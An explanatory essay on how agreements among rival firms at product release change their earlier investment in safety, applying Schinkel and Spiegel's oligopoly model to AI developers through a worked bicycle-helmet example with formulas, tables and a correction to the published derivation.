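# How coordination at deployment changes firms' earlier investment in safety

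## What firms choose before and at release, and what they can coordinate

A firm that sells a risky product makes at least two decisions. Before release, it decides how much to invest in safety. At release, it sets a price, a quantity or a launch date. Rival firms can make either decision separately or by agreement. Economists have studied such mixtures of competition and agreement since at least the 1980s, mostly for research, advertising and factory capacity. One question from that work now applies to artificial intelligence (AI): if rival developers agree on how they release their products, will each of them spend more or less on safety beforehand?

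In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the leading AI developers coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies under antitrust law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

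An agreement to coordinate at release could lower or raise firms' earlier investment. Firms that no longer compete for customers may see little reason to improve their products, or they may invest more because the agreement protects the profit from a better product. Determining which requires a model that includes both the investment decision and the release decision.

### Two decisions, one after the other

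For example, two makers of bicycle helmets each decide in winter whether to pay for extra crash testing and redesign. This is the maker's safety effort, written as v in formulas. In spring, each sees what the other did, and both decide how many helmets to supply for the season. Game theorists call any situation where each party's result depends on the others' choices a game, and this one has two stages.

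This example uses invented numbers and the form of demand that Schinkel and Spiegel (2017) use in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*. A helmet costs €10 to make. Without the extra testing, a maker's price starts at €100 and falls by €1 for every thousand helmets the maker supplies and by €0.50 for every thousand its rival supplies. The ratio of the second effect to the first, 0.5, is the substitutability of the products (γ), which runs from 0 for unrelated goods to 1 for identical ones. The testing programme costs €700,000 and adds €15 to what buyers will pay for a helmet.

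Backward induction means solving the last decision first. By spring the makers have already spent the testing money, so only the season's sales matter. If neither maker has tested, each maker's most profitable supply is 36,000 helmets when it expects the other to supply 36,000. Neither can gain by changing its choice alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Each helmet sells for €46 and each maker earns €1,296,000. If only one maker has tested, it supplies 44,000 helmets in equilibrium and its rival supplies 34,000. If both have tested, each supplies 42,000.

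In winter, each maker can work out what every combination of testing decisions will earn it in spring. Testing adds €640,000 to its spring profit if the rival does not test and €608,000 if the rival does. Both figures are below the €700,000 cost of testing, so neither maker tests.

A Nash equilibrium for the whole game is too weak a standard because it can rest on a threat that a firm would not carry out. One maker might announce in winter that it will ship 80,000 helmets if the other one tests. A rival who believed this would skip the testing, so the threat would never be acted on and the pair of plans could be a Nash equilibrium. But shipping 80,000 helmets would push the threatening maker's own price below the €10 that each helmet costs it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires the plans to be best responses to each other at every point the game could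 reach, including points it never does reach. Schinkel and Spiegel solve their model for subgame-perfect equilibria, which can be found by backward induction.

The helmet makers choose quantities, as sellers of spring water do in Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model. Joseph Bertrand showed in 1883 that the same sellers reach a different equilibrium if they choose prices. Hill makes this point in *Mankiw 9th Edn Chapter 17* against textbooks that speak of "the" equilibrium of such a market. For the untested helmets, price competition gives a price of €40 instead of €46, sales of 40,000 each, and a profit of €1,200,000. The gap between the two prices widens as the products become more alike. If the helmets were identical, price competition would drive the price down to the €10 cost, while quantity competition would leave it at €40. The better assumption depends on the industry.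 Schinkel and Spiegel think quantity competition is a fair approximation for shrimp fishing and the closure of coal plants, and price competition a better one for washing machines.

### Four arrangements

Two decisions, each taken separately or jointly, give four arrangements.

| | Release chosen separately | Release chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety effort chosen separately** | No coordination | Deployment coordination |
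| **Safety effort chosen jointly** | Safety coordination | Full coordination |

No coordination is the benchmark for judging the other three arrangements. Under deployment coordination, each firm chooses its own safety effort, but the firms set price, output or release together. Schinkel and Spiegel call this a production cartel. Under safety coordination, the firms choose their safety effort together and then compete for customers. Steen and Sørgard (2009), in their survey *Semicollusion*, use the broader term "semicollusion" for any case where firms collude in some choices and compete in others. Their definition covers both deployment coordination and safety coordination, though many authors use the term only for deployment coordination. "Collusion" in this literature does not necessarily mean a crime. Schinkel and Spiegel study agreements that a competition authority has exempted, so the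 firms can write binding contracts.

The difference between the mixed arrangements also matters legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical threat information from coordinating on development pace, output or release timing. A 2014 policy statement by the US antitrust agencies offers a useful model for information sharing, but it does not necessarily settle whether firms may coordinate on pace, output or timing.

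Suppose the helmet makers sign an agreement about spring only. They choose the two quantities that give the largest total profit, and each keeps what its own helmets earn. If neither has tested, each now supplies 30,000 helmets at €55. If only one has tested, it supplies 40,000 helmets and its rival supplies 25,000. The table shows one maker's profit in thousands of euros, before subtracting the cost of testing.

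| Who has tested | Output chosen separately | Output chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither maker | 1,296 | 1,350 |
| Only this maker | 1,936 | 2,100 |
| Only its rival | 1,156 | 1,125 |
| Both makers | 1,764 | 1,837.5 |

Testing is now worth €750,000 to a maker whose rival does not test and €712,500 to one whose rival does. Both figures exceed the €700,000 cost of testing, so both makers test, although their agreement has no terms about testing. Each ends up with €1,137,500 after paying for it, less than it earned with no agreement, so it is far from certain that they would sign. The example uses €700,000 because the agreement changes the makers' decision at that cost. At €600,000 both would test with or without the agreement, and at €800,000 neither would. The agreement raises the reward for testing whatever testing costs.

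### Three relations that share two words

Economists use "complements" and "substitutes" to describe at least three relationships in this game, and knowing which term fits one of them is little help in predicting which fits the others.

When the makers compete in quantities, a maker that expects its rival to supply 4,000 more helmets cuts its own supply by 1,000. Their release choices are then strategic substitutes, because more by one makes the other want to do less. When they compete in prices, a maker that expects its rival to charge €4 more raises its own price by €1, so the choices are strategic complements. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. An aggressive move in one market can help or hurt a firm in another by changing what its competitors do there, and the paper shows that the distinction between substitutes and complements helps determine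 which.

Each maker's safety effort also makes the other's slightly less attractive. Testing brings in €640,000 if the rival has not tested and €608,000 if it has. The efforts are therefore strategic substitutes, and they remain so under the spring agreement, where the figures are €750,000 and €712,500. In AI, Amodei hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which one company's care induces more care from its competitors. This amounts to a claim that safety efforts are strategic complements.

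How deployment coordination affects safety effort depends on whether it raises or lowers the marginal return to effort, which is the extra profit a firm earns from one more unit of safety effort, before paying for that unit. Coordination and effort are complements if coordination raises this return and substitutes if it lowers it. In the helmet market, the agreement raises the value of testing from €640,000 to €750,000 when the rival does not test, and from €608,000 to €712,500 when it does. Coordination and testing are therefore complements, even though the two makers' efforts are substitutes for each other.

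The result also holds if the makers would otherwise compete on price. Testing would then be worth about €625,000 or €588,000, again less than under the agreement. More generally, Schinkel and Spiegel show that their ranking of the arrangements does not depend on whether firms respond to each other's release choices by doing more or by doing less, provided that effort is costly enough for the model to have a well-behaved solution under price competition.

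### Where the idea came from

Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, studied firms that compete in capital, which includes goodwill and technical skill as well as plant, while they bargain over price and market shares. They explained that firms would leave capital out of the agreement because investment is slow to change and rivals see it only with a lag, so a firm that agreed to limit its capital could be left badly short if the agreement collapsed. A price is easy to change. A long testing programme looks much like their kind of capital. If the same reasoning holds for safety effort, firms will find it easier to agree about release than about safety.

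Fershtman and Muller use continuous time rather than two stages, but their main result on investment addresses a similar question. In the long run, two firms that agree on price hold more combined capital than two that do not if and only if each firm's gain from the agreement grows with its own capital. The helmet makers meet this condition. When its rival has not tested, a maker gains €54,000 from the spring agreement if it has not tested either, and €164,000 if it has. The difference of €110,000 is also the amount by which the agreement raised the value of testing.

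d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, took up the opposite mixture, in which companies share their research and stay rivals in the marketplace. They compared it with rivalry throughout and with collusion that extends to the product, and left out the case of separate research followed by a joint market policy. Their answer turned on spillovers, the share of one firm's effort that also benefits its rival: joint research raises spending when spillovers are large enough and lowers it when they are small, as their erratum of 1990 restates after misprints had obscured the result.

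Schinkel and Spiegel put all four arrangements into one model. They were prompted by events in the Netherlands, where the competition authority had become receptive to the claim that agreements among competitors can promote sustainable products. It had been asked to judge plans to shut coal plants and to take ordinary chicken off supermarket shelves. Officials were more willing to let firms coordinate on sustainability than on output or prices. Schinkel and Spiegel found that this preference is backwards unless spillovers are large, because deployment coordination otherwise yields the most effort of the four arrangements.

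In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, v stands for sustainability, and it affects firms' profits only by raising what buyers will pay. It can represent safety instead to the extent that buyers notice and value safety, as they may with a helmet's crash rating. The model leaves out the concerns of non-consumers, so it does not capture dangers to people who never buy the product. That is a large omission for many of the harms that people fear from AI.

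### What to find out about an agreement

Anyone who wants to apply this reasoning to a real agreement has to collect some facts first.

1. Who chooses what. The label on an agreement is a poor guide, and a single document can cover both decisions. Amodei's proposal has safety standards and limits on pace in the same step. Elon Musk's remark, in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research would hardly slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, describes something much closer to pure deployment coordination.

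2. In what order. The helmet makers could not go back and test in spring. Schinkel and Spiegel contrast their own result with a model by Myles and Hashimzade (2014), where firms choose prices and environmental investment at the same moment and a cartel invests less. A developer that can still add safeguards on launch day, or strip them out, is somewhere between the two models.

3. What rivals observe before they commit themselves. When one helmet maker tests, its rival sees this and cuts supply from 36,000 to 34,000. If the rival had to fix its production run without knowing, it would stay at 36,000, and testing would be worth about €44,000 less to the maker that paid for it. Much safety work inside a company is invisible to competitors until the product is out, and some of it stays invisible afterwards.

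4. Who pays for harm. If buyers bear the harm and know the risk, safety shows up in the price. If courts or insurers charge it to the firm, safety effort saves money even when buyers notice nothing. If strangers bear it and nobody sends the firm a bill, effort that protects them earns the firm nothing under any of the four arrangements, and an agreement that merely makes sales more profitable gives it no reason to start.

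## How much firms invest in safety under each arrangement

The helmet makers could only choose whether to test, but Schinkel and Spiegel let each firm choose any amount of effort, and they solve the game for all four arrangements. Their v can be read as safety that buyers notice and value, and each unit of it adds one unit of money to what buyers will pay for the product.

### The model

Two firms sell competing products at these prices:

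p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

p₂ = a + v₂ − q₂ − γq₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the quantities the firms supply, and γ is the substitutability of their products. The constant a is the price at which demand for a product with no safety effort would fall to zero if the rival supplied nothing. Each unit costs k to make, and the solution depends on a and k only through their difference, A = a − k. For the helmets, a is €100, k is €10 and A is €90.

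Effort of v costs the firm rv²/2. Because of the square, each further unit of effort costs more than the one before, and the cost of one more unit is rv. The number r sets how steeply this cost climbs. The bill does not depend on how many units the firm later sells, which suits a crash-testing programme or a redesign. Firm 1's profit is its margin times its output, minus the cost of effort:

(A + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂)q₁ − rv₁²/2

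The firms are identical, so they exert the same effort in every solution. The derivation still has to let v₁ and v₂ differ, because a firm that chooses its effort separately needs to know what would happen if it alone changed its effort.

### Solving the release stage

Suppose first that the firms choose output separately, each knowing the other's effort. If firm 1 supplies one more unit, it earns the margin on that unit but lowers its own price by one on all q₁ units. It stops where the two effects balance, at A + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂ = q₁. Firm 2 has a matching condition, and solving the pair gives

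q₁ = [2(A + v₁) − γ(A + v₂)] / (4 − γ²)

The margin equals the output at this point, so firm 1 earns q₁² before the cost of effort. In the first example, the untested helmet makers each supplied 36,000 helmets at a margin of €36.

If they choose output jointly, they also count the damage to the other product. One more unit from firm 1 lowers firm 2's price by γ on all q₂ units, so the margin must now equal q₁ + γq₂. The solution is

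q₁ = [A + v₁ − γ(A + v₂)] / [2(1 − γ²)]

Firm 1's margin is A + v₁ − (q₁ + γq₂). The firms set it equal to q₁ + γq₂, so it is half of A + v₁. Since each firm keeps the profit on its own product, firm 1 earns q₁(A + v₁)/2 before the cost of effort.

### Solving the effort stage

In each arrangement the firms raise effort until one more unit brings in as much as it costs, which is rv.

Without coordination, one more unit of v₁ raises firm 1's output by 2/(4 − γ²), so its profit, q₁², rises by 4q₁/(4 − γ²). When both firms make the same effort, each supplies (A + v)/(2 + γ). Substituting this output for q₁ gives rv = 4(A + v)/[(2 − γ)(2 + γ)²].

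Under safety coordination, the firms still compete at release, so outputs follow the same rule, but the firms now choose v₁ to maximize their combined profit. One more unit of v₁ reduces firm 2's output by γ/(4 − γ²) and its profit by 2γq₂/(4 − γ²). When both firms invest v and produce q, subtracting this loss from firm 1's gain leaves 2q/(2 + γ), which gives rv = 2(A + v)/(2 + γ)².

Under deployment coordination, a unit of extra effort raises a firm's margin by one half on everything it sells, which is worth q₁/2. The firm also sells 1/[2(1 − γ²)] more units under the joint plan, each earning (A + v₁)/2. With equal effort, each firm supplies (A + v)/[2(1 + γ)], so the two gains add up to (2 − γ)(A + v)/[4(1 − γ²)]. The firm chooses its effort so that this sum equals rv.

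Under full coordination, the firms will choose the outputs that maximise their joint profit, so a small change in those outputs has no first-order effect on it. The only first-order gain from an extra unit of safety is therefore that buyers pay one unit of money more for each of the q₁ units. This gives rv = q, or rv = (A + v)/[2(1 + γ)].

All four conditions have the same form:

rv = M(A + v), and therefore v = AM/(r − M)

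The left side of the first equation is the cost of one more unit of effort, and the right side is the marginal return to effort. When the firms choose effort jointly, that return includes the effect on the rival's profit. M depends only on γ and the arrangement. This form rearranges equations 8, 9, 11 and 12 in Schinkel and Spiegel's article. For example, equation 8 gives effort with no coordination as 4A/[r(2 − γ)(2 + γ)² − 4], and dividing top and bottom by (2 − γ)(2 + γ)² turns it into AM/(r − M).

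### A worked example

Take A = 1, γ = 0.5 and r = 2.

| Arrangement | M | M at γ = 0.5 | Effort per firm | Output per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment coordination | (2 − γ)/[4(1 − γ²)] | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| No coordination | 4/[(2 − γ)(2 + γ)²] | 0.427 | 0.271 | 0.508 |
| Full coordination | 1/[2(1 + γ)] | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Safety coordination | 2/(2 + γ)² | 0.320 | 0.190 | 0.476 |

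Effort and output both grow in proportion to A, so multiplying the figures by 90 converts them to the helmet example. Suppose the makers can now buy a testing programme of any size, and that adding €v to what buyers will pay for a helmet costs v² thousand euros, which is what r = 2 means. With no coordination, each maker adds €24.41 to the value of a helmet, supplies about 45,800 helmets and sells them at €55.76. With an agreement on output alone, each adds €30, supplies 40,000 and charges €70. Each maker stops at €30 because one more euro of value would cost it about €60,000 and bring in about the same amount.

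Spending differs more than effort across the arrangements, because cost rises with the square of effort. Each maker spends about €596,000 on testing without any agreement and €900,000 under deployment coordination, so coordination raises effort by 23 per cent and spending by 51 per cent. If the makers instead agree on testing and compete on sales, each spends about €294,000, less than half of what it spends with no agreement.

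Coordination at deployment produces the safest helmets, but they cost more and fewer people buy them, so the effort figures alone do not show whether buyers are better off.

The order is the same if the firms compete in prices. A firm would then choose effort of 0.262 with no coordination and 0.174 under safety coordination. Effort stays at 0.333 and 0.200 under the two arrangements with a joint release decision, because firms that maximise joint profit reach the same prices and outputs whether they agree on prices or on outputs.

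### A check with unrelated products

Any mistake in these formulas is likely to show up at γ = 0, where the two products are unrelated. Setting γ to zero gives 4/8 with no coordination, 2/4 under safety coordination, 2/4 under deployment coordination and 1/2 under full coordination, all of which equal one half.

When γ is zero, every arrangement must give the same effort, because neither firm's output affects the other's price and each firm is a monopolist in its own market. If a helmet maker and a garden hose maker signed an agreement about output, effort or both, the choices that maximised their total profit would be the ones each would have made alone. With A = 1 and r = 2, effort at γ = 0 is 0.333 in every arrangement. Deployment coordination also gives 0.333 at γ = 0.5, but this is a coincidence. Its M is one half when γ is zero, falls slightly to its lowest point near γ = 0.27, and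 returns to one half at γ = 0.5.

### An error in the published derivation

The 2017 article contains a slip in these steps. Schinkel and Spiegel write that under deployment coordination a firm's margin depends only on its rival's effort, so that firm 1 earns (A + v₂)/2 on each unit. Their March 2016 working paper contains the same statement, which rules out a typesetting error.

The margin in fact depends on the firm's own effort, as the release-stage condition above implies and the helmet example confirms. When only one maker had tested and the two set output together, the tested helmets sold for €62.50, with a margin of €52.50, which is half the sum of €90 and €15. The untested helmets sold for €55, with a margin of €45, which is half of €90. *Production agreements, sustainability investments, and consumer welfare* (Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren, 2022), a follow-up to the first article,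 uses the correct margin.

The slip matters to anyone who rederives the result from the text. Using the wrong margin counts the gain from extra output but omits the gain of q₁/2 from a higher margin. The first-order condition printed in the article has this flaw. In the worked example it gives effort of 0.200, below the 0.271 without coordination, which would reverse the article's main finding. It also fails the check at γ = 0, where it puts M at one quarter. But the article's final formula for effort, equation 11, matches both the correct derivation and the formula in the follow-up. The finding therefore stands, although the article's remark that a firm's own effort does not affect its price is wrong.

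### The ranking

In Schinkel and Spiegel's Proposition 1, effort is highest under deployment coordination, followed by no coordination, full coordination, and then safety coordination. Effort is v = AM/(r − M), which rises with M, so an arrangement with a larger M has higher effort. The ranking therefore holds for any values of A and r, the parameters for costs and demand, provided that r is large enough for the solutions to exist.

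M is larger under deployment coordination than under no coordination if (4 − γ²)² > 16(1 − γ²), which reduces to 8γ² + γ⁴ > 0. It is larger under no coordination than under full coordination if 4γ + 2γ² + γ³ > 0, and larger under full coordination than under safety coordination if γ² > 0. All three conditions hold for any γ above zero.

In these expressions, only the comparison between no coordination and full coordination contains a term in γ, which is much larger than a term in γ² when γ is small. So when products are weak substitutes, choosing effort jointly changes firms' effort much more than choosing output jointly does. The table gives effort per firm for A = 1 and r = 2, with the socially optimal level in the last column.

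| γ | Deployment coordination | No coordination | Full coordination | Safety coordination | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.271 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.556 | 0.268 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.400 |

Deployment coordination raises safety effort by about 4 per cent over no coordination when γ = 0.25, and doubles it when γ = 0.75. Anyone who relies on this model to predict that an agreement on release will greatly increase safety effort is therefore assuming that buyers switch easily between the firms' products. Safety coordination also cuts effort by more as γ rises, from about 16 per cent at 0.25 to about 43 per cent at 0.75.

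So far effort has been a fixed cost, but many safety measures also make each unit more expensive to produce, as a thicker liner does for a helmet. Schinkel and Spiegel note that their ranking holds as long as a unit of effort adds less to the cost of making the product than to what buyers will pay for it. If higher unit costs absorb half of the added value, effort in the worked example falls to 0.133 under deployment coordination, 0.113 with none, 0.087 under full coordination and 0.083 under safety coordination. If effort adds more to unit cost than to what buyers will pay, firms make no effort under any of the four arrangements.

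*Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* (2024) finds the same direction of effect in a later oligopoly model, where firms may care about responsible production for its own sake as well as for profit. In that model, agreements on the level of effort reduce it by weakening both motives, and effort rises only if firms may coordinate on output alone. This addresses one doubt about applying the earlier model to safety, since some managers surely want a safe product whether or not it sells better. Spillovers threaten the ranking more seriously, because large ones can make safety coordination the arrangement with the most investment in safety.

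### How much effort would be best

Effort uses money that could be spent elsewhere, so more of it is not always better. Schinkel and Spiegel compare the four arrangements with the choice of a planner who maximises the sum of both firms' profits and consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay.

The planner would have firms supply each product until its price fell to the unit cost k, so each firm would produce (A + v)/(1 + γ). It would raise effort until rv equals that output, since one more unit of v is worth one unit of money to each buyer. The optimum also fits the compact form, with M = 1/(1 + γ).

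This is twice the M of full coordination. For any level of effort, firms that set output jointly supply half as much as the planner would, and an improvement is worth less when fewer people buy the product. In the worked example, the planner would choose effort of 0.5 and output of 1 per firm, so both effort and output are too low under all four arrangements. Deployment coordination brings effort closest to the planner's level, but its output is less than half the planner's.

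When the products are close enough substitutes, deployment coordination produces too much effort. Its M exceeds the planner's if (2 − γ)/[4(1 − γ)] is greater than 1, which happens when γ is above 2/3. Below that threshold it produces too little effort, and the other three arrangements produce too little at every γ (Proposition 3). At γ = 0.75, the optimal effort is 0.4, but firms under deployment coordination choose 0.556. Part of the excess is spending to win sales from each other, since the joint output plan gives a larger share to the firm with the better product.

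The threshold of 2/3 may be misleading for safety, because the planner in the model counts only the firms and their buyers. If effort also benefits bystanders by an amount that does not depend on how many units the firms sell, the best level of effort is higher than the last column of the table shows. A level that looks excessive for buyers may then be too low for everyone together.

There is also a limit on how far the formula for deployment coordination reaches. The 2017 article assumes that r is at least 1, and adds that firms' profits stop being well behaved if γ is too close to 1. Schinkel and colleagues give an explicit bound in the follow-up. When effort leaves unit cost unchanged, it requires

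r ≥ (2 − γ)² / [8(1 − γ)(1 − γ²)]

The lower bound on r is 0.75 at γ = 0.5, 1.2 at γ = 2/3 and 2.5 at γ = 0.8. Overinvestment begins at γ = 2/3, where r = 1 is already too low. With r = 2 at γ = 0.8, the formula gives effort of 0.714, but a firm that invested this much would lose money. It would do better to invest nothing and sell nothing, so 0.714 cannot be an equilibrium.

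## Telling whether deployment coordination and safety effort are complements or substitutes

The formulas for effort show that an agreement on output raises effort, but not why. Someone judging a real agreement will rarely know the demand curve, so they need to know which features of a market produce the result. Schinkel and Spiegel's article contains a more general argument that splits the marginal return to effort into parts, whose signs one can often work out without the full model.

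### The parts of the marginal return

A firm's effort affects its own profit in three ways. It raises what buyers will pay for the product, it changes how much the rival supplies, and it changes how much the firm itself supplies. The marginal return to firm 1's effort is the sum of the three:

∂π₁/∂v₁ + (∂π₁/∂q₂)(dq₂/dv₁) + (∂π₁/∂q₁)(dq₁/dv₁)

Here π₁ is firm 1's profit before the cost of effort. The expression ∂π₁/∂q₂ is the change in that profit per extra unit of q₂ when nothing else changes, and dq₂/dv₁ is the change in the rival's output per extra unit of v₁. If the firms choose effort jointly, firm 1 also counts the effects on firm 2's profit. Schinkel and Spiegel cover both cases with one condition (equation 13), in which φ is 1 when firms choose effort jointly and 0 when they choose it separately. Their equations 14 to 17 apply the condition to the four arrangements.

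Suppose neither helmet maker has made any effort yet, and one considers raising what buyers will pay for its helmets by €1.

Without coordination, each maker supplies 36,000 helmets, so the direct effect is worth €36,000. The rival responds to the better helmet by supplying 133 fewer of its own, which raises the first maker's price by about 7 cents and brings in another €2,400. The first maker also supplies 533 more helmets, but they add almost nothing to its profit because it was already supplying the most profitable number. The total gain is €38,400.

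With an agreement on output, each maker supplies 30,000 helmets, and the direct effect falls to €30,000. The joint plan also moves production towards the better product, so the first maker supplies 667 more helmets and its rival 333 fewer. The rival's cut raises the first maker's price by about 17 cents, which is worth €5,000. The first maker also gains from its own extra output, because the agreement had kept its output below the level it would choose for itself. One more helmet earns a margin of €45 and costs €30 in lower prices on its other helmets, so it adds €15 to the maker's profit, and 667 add €10,000. The three effects total €45,000.

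If the makers choose effort jointly, they subtract the harm to the rival. Under safety coordination, the 533 extra helmets lower the rival's price by about 27 cents, which costs it €9,600. Under full coordination, the 667 extra helmets lower the rival's price, which costs it €10,000, and it loses another €5,000 because it supplies 333 fewer helmets.

The table gives the return to the first euro of added value, in thousands of euros. Dividing the totals by 90 gives the values of M in the earlier worked example.

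| Effect | No coordination | Deployment coordination | Safety coordination | Full coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher value to buyers | 36.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 30.0 |
| Change in rival's output | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Change in own output | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Harm to rival | not counted | not counted | −9.6 | −15.0 |
| Total | 38.4 | 45.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |

Schinkel and Spiegel also describe a firm's effort as harming its rival when both outputs stay fixed. In their model this effect is zero because firm 1's effort does not appear in the formula for firm 2's price, so effort harms the rival only through changes in output.

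Leahy and Neary confirm this in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries* for any number of identical firms and a wide range of demand curves. They find that without spillovers, choosing research jointly makes no difference to how much firms do if they commit to research and output at the same time. It reduces research only if firms choose output later, in response to that research. Research in their model lowers production costs, but their reasoning carries over to effort that buyers value because, with the linear demand used here, cutting a helmet's cost by €1 has the same effect on both makers' profits as adding €1 to its value.

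### Lost volume and extra output

A firm that sells fewer units earns less from improving each of them, which is a good reason to expect a cartel to neglect its products. This effect lowers the helmet maker's return by €6,000. The agreement raises effort only because two gains outweigh this loss: €10,000 from the maker's own extra output and an additional €2,600 from the larger cut in the rival's output.

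The balance depends on how readily buyers switch between the products. The table shows, in thousands of euros, how an output agreement changes the return to the first euro of added value.

| γ | Lower volume | Own output | Rival's output | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −4.0 | +4.8 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 0.5 | −6.0 | +10.0 | +2.6 | +6.6 |
| 0.75 | −7.0 | +22.0 | +11.2 | +26.2 |

When the products are close substitutes, the gains are several times the loss. When they are weak substitutes, the gains and the loss nearly cancel, and a fairly small effect that the model leaves out could reverse the sign of the total. There is therefore much less reason to predict more effort from an agreement between firms with distinct products.

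Schinkel and Spiegel attribute the own-output gain to the limit that a production agreement places on sales. Each firm would like to sell more than the agreement permits, and a better product gets it a larger share of the joint output. Since the firms can no longer compete for sales at release, they compete for that share earlier, through effort. This explanation depends on the agreement adjusting output to the quality of each product. If the firms fixed their outputs in advance, regardless of effort, both gains would disappear and only the lost volume would remain.

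### What has to hold in general

Schinkel and Spiegel say that their result does not depend on linear demand, and they name the conditions behind it:

1. More output from one firm reduces the other's profit. This is true of rivals selling to the same buyers, but not of firms whose products make each other more useful, such as a helmet and a bicycle.
2. A firm that makes more effort supplies more. Buyers must therefore notice the effort and value it, and the firm must be able to expand.
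3. A firm's effort reduces its rival's output more when the firms choose outputs jointly than when they choose separately. For the helmets the reductions are 333 and 133. In practice, the agreement has to shift production towards the better product more strongly than competition would.
4. A firm's effort changes its own output more than its rival's. This condition matters only for ranking full coordination above safety coordination.

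According to the article, the first three conditions are enough for deployment coordination to produce more effort than no coordination. The argument relies on the sum of the direct effect and the rival-output effect being larger under deployment coordination, but the article compares these effects as though the firms sold the same volume in both arrangements. For the helmets, the sum is smaller with the agreement (€35,000) than without it (€38,400). In the linear model, the sum is larger with the agreement only if γ is above about 0.67. At lower values, the agreement still raises effort because the own-output effect more than makes up the difference.

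The ranking in the linear model is unaffected, because it follows from the exact formulas. For other forms of demand, one also has to know how far the agreement would cut output, since a deep enough cut could make effort less profitable even if all three conditions held.

### Partial coordination

So far the firms have either agreed fully on output or not at all. To call deployment coordination and safety effort complements, one should also show that a small increase in coordination raises the return to effort. Real agreements are often partial, and firms may not fully comply with them.

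Suppose that at release each firm maximises its own profit plus θ times its rival's. The firms do not coordinate if θ is 0, and they maximise joint profit if θ is 1. Each firm still chooses its safety effort to maximise only its own profit. This extension follows in a few steps from Schinkel and Spiegel's model, but it does not appear in their article.

When firm 1 supplies one more unit, it now counts a fraction θ of the harm to firm 2. Its output satisfies

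2q₁ + tq₂ = A + v₁, where t = γ(1 + θ)

Firm 2 has a matching condition. Solving the two together gives

q₁ = [2(A + v₁) − t(A + v₂)] / (4 − t²)

This is the formula for separate output choices with t in place of γ. In setting their outputs, the firms act as if their products were closer substitutes than they are. Firm 1's margin equals q₁ + θγq₂, so before the cost of effort it earns

q₁² + θγq₁q₂

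One more unit of v₁ raises q₁ by 2/(4 − t²) and lowers q₂ by t/(4 − t²). When both firms make the same effort, each supplies (A + v)/(2 + t). Putting these into the change in firm 1's profit gives a marginal return of M(θ)(A + v), with

M(θ) = [4 + θγ(2 − t)] / [(4 − t²)(2 + t)]

The formula matches the earlier results at both extremes of θ. At θ = 0, t equals γ and the formula becomes 4/[(2 − γ)(2 + γ)²], the value for no coordination. At θ = 1, t equals 2γ and the formula simplifies to (2 − γ)/[4(1 − γ²)], the value for deployment coordination.

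M starts to rise with the first small step away from θ = 0. Its slope there is

γ²(8 − 2γ + γ²) / [(2 − γ)²(2 + γ)³]

which is positive for any γ above zero. It also keeps rising all the way to θ = 1. At any θ, the slope has the same sign as 8t − 2t² + t³ − 2θγ(2 − t)². Since θγ is never more than half of t, this expression is at least 4t + 2t², which is positive. In the linear model, then, there is no minimum amount of coordination below which the effect vanishes or changes direction.

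| γ | M at θ = 0 | M at θ = 0.5 | M at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.452 | 0.459 | 0.467 |
| 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.456 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.423 | 0.507 | 0.714 |

Later steps toward full agreement on output add more than early ones. At γ = 0.75, going halfway produces less than a third of the total rise. With γ = 0.5 and r = 2, each helmet maker adds €24.41 of value at θ = 0, €26.60 at θ = 0.5 and €30 at θ = 1. The effect of a loosely kept agreement would be in the same direction but might be hard to detect.

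### Rivals' efforts are still substitutes

In the helmet example, one maker's testing made the other's less valuable with or without the agreement. The cross-effect measures this in general: it is the change in firm 1's marginal return when firm 2 makes one more unit of effort. With no coordination it is

−4γ / (4 − γ²)²

and under deployment coordination it is

−γ / [4(1 − γ²)]

Both are negative, so the efforts are always strategic substitutes in this model. At γ = 0.5 the values are −0.142 and −0.167.

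The output agreement strengthens the substitution at every γ above zero. With r = 2 again, if a regulator required one helmet maker to add €1 more value than it had planned, the other would cut its own improvement by about 10 cents without the agreement and by about 12.5 cents with it.

Effort can still rise at both firms because the agreement gives each a reason to do more whatever the other does. If both start at €24.41, a firm that signed the agreement and expected its rival to stay at €24.41 would raise its effort to €30.70. The rival has the same incentive, but each firm has slightly less reason to do more as the other's effort rises, so both settle at €30.

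### When firms compete on price

If firms set prices, which are strategic complements, M with no coordination becomes

2(2 − γ²) / [(2 − γ)(4 − γ²)(1 + γ)]

and under safety coordination it becomes

2(1 − γ) / [(2 − γ)²(1 + γ)]

At γ = 0.5 these are 0.415 and 0.296, while the values for deployment coordination and full coordination stay at 0.500 and 0.333.

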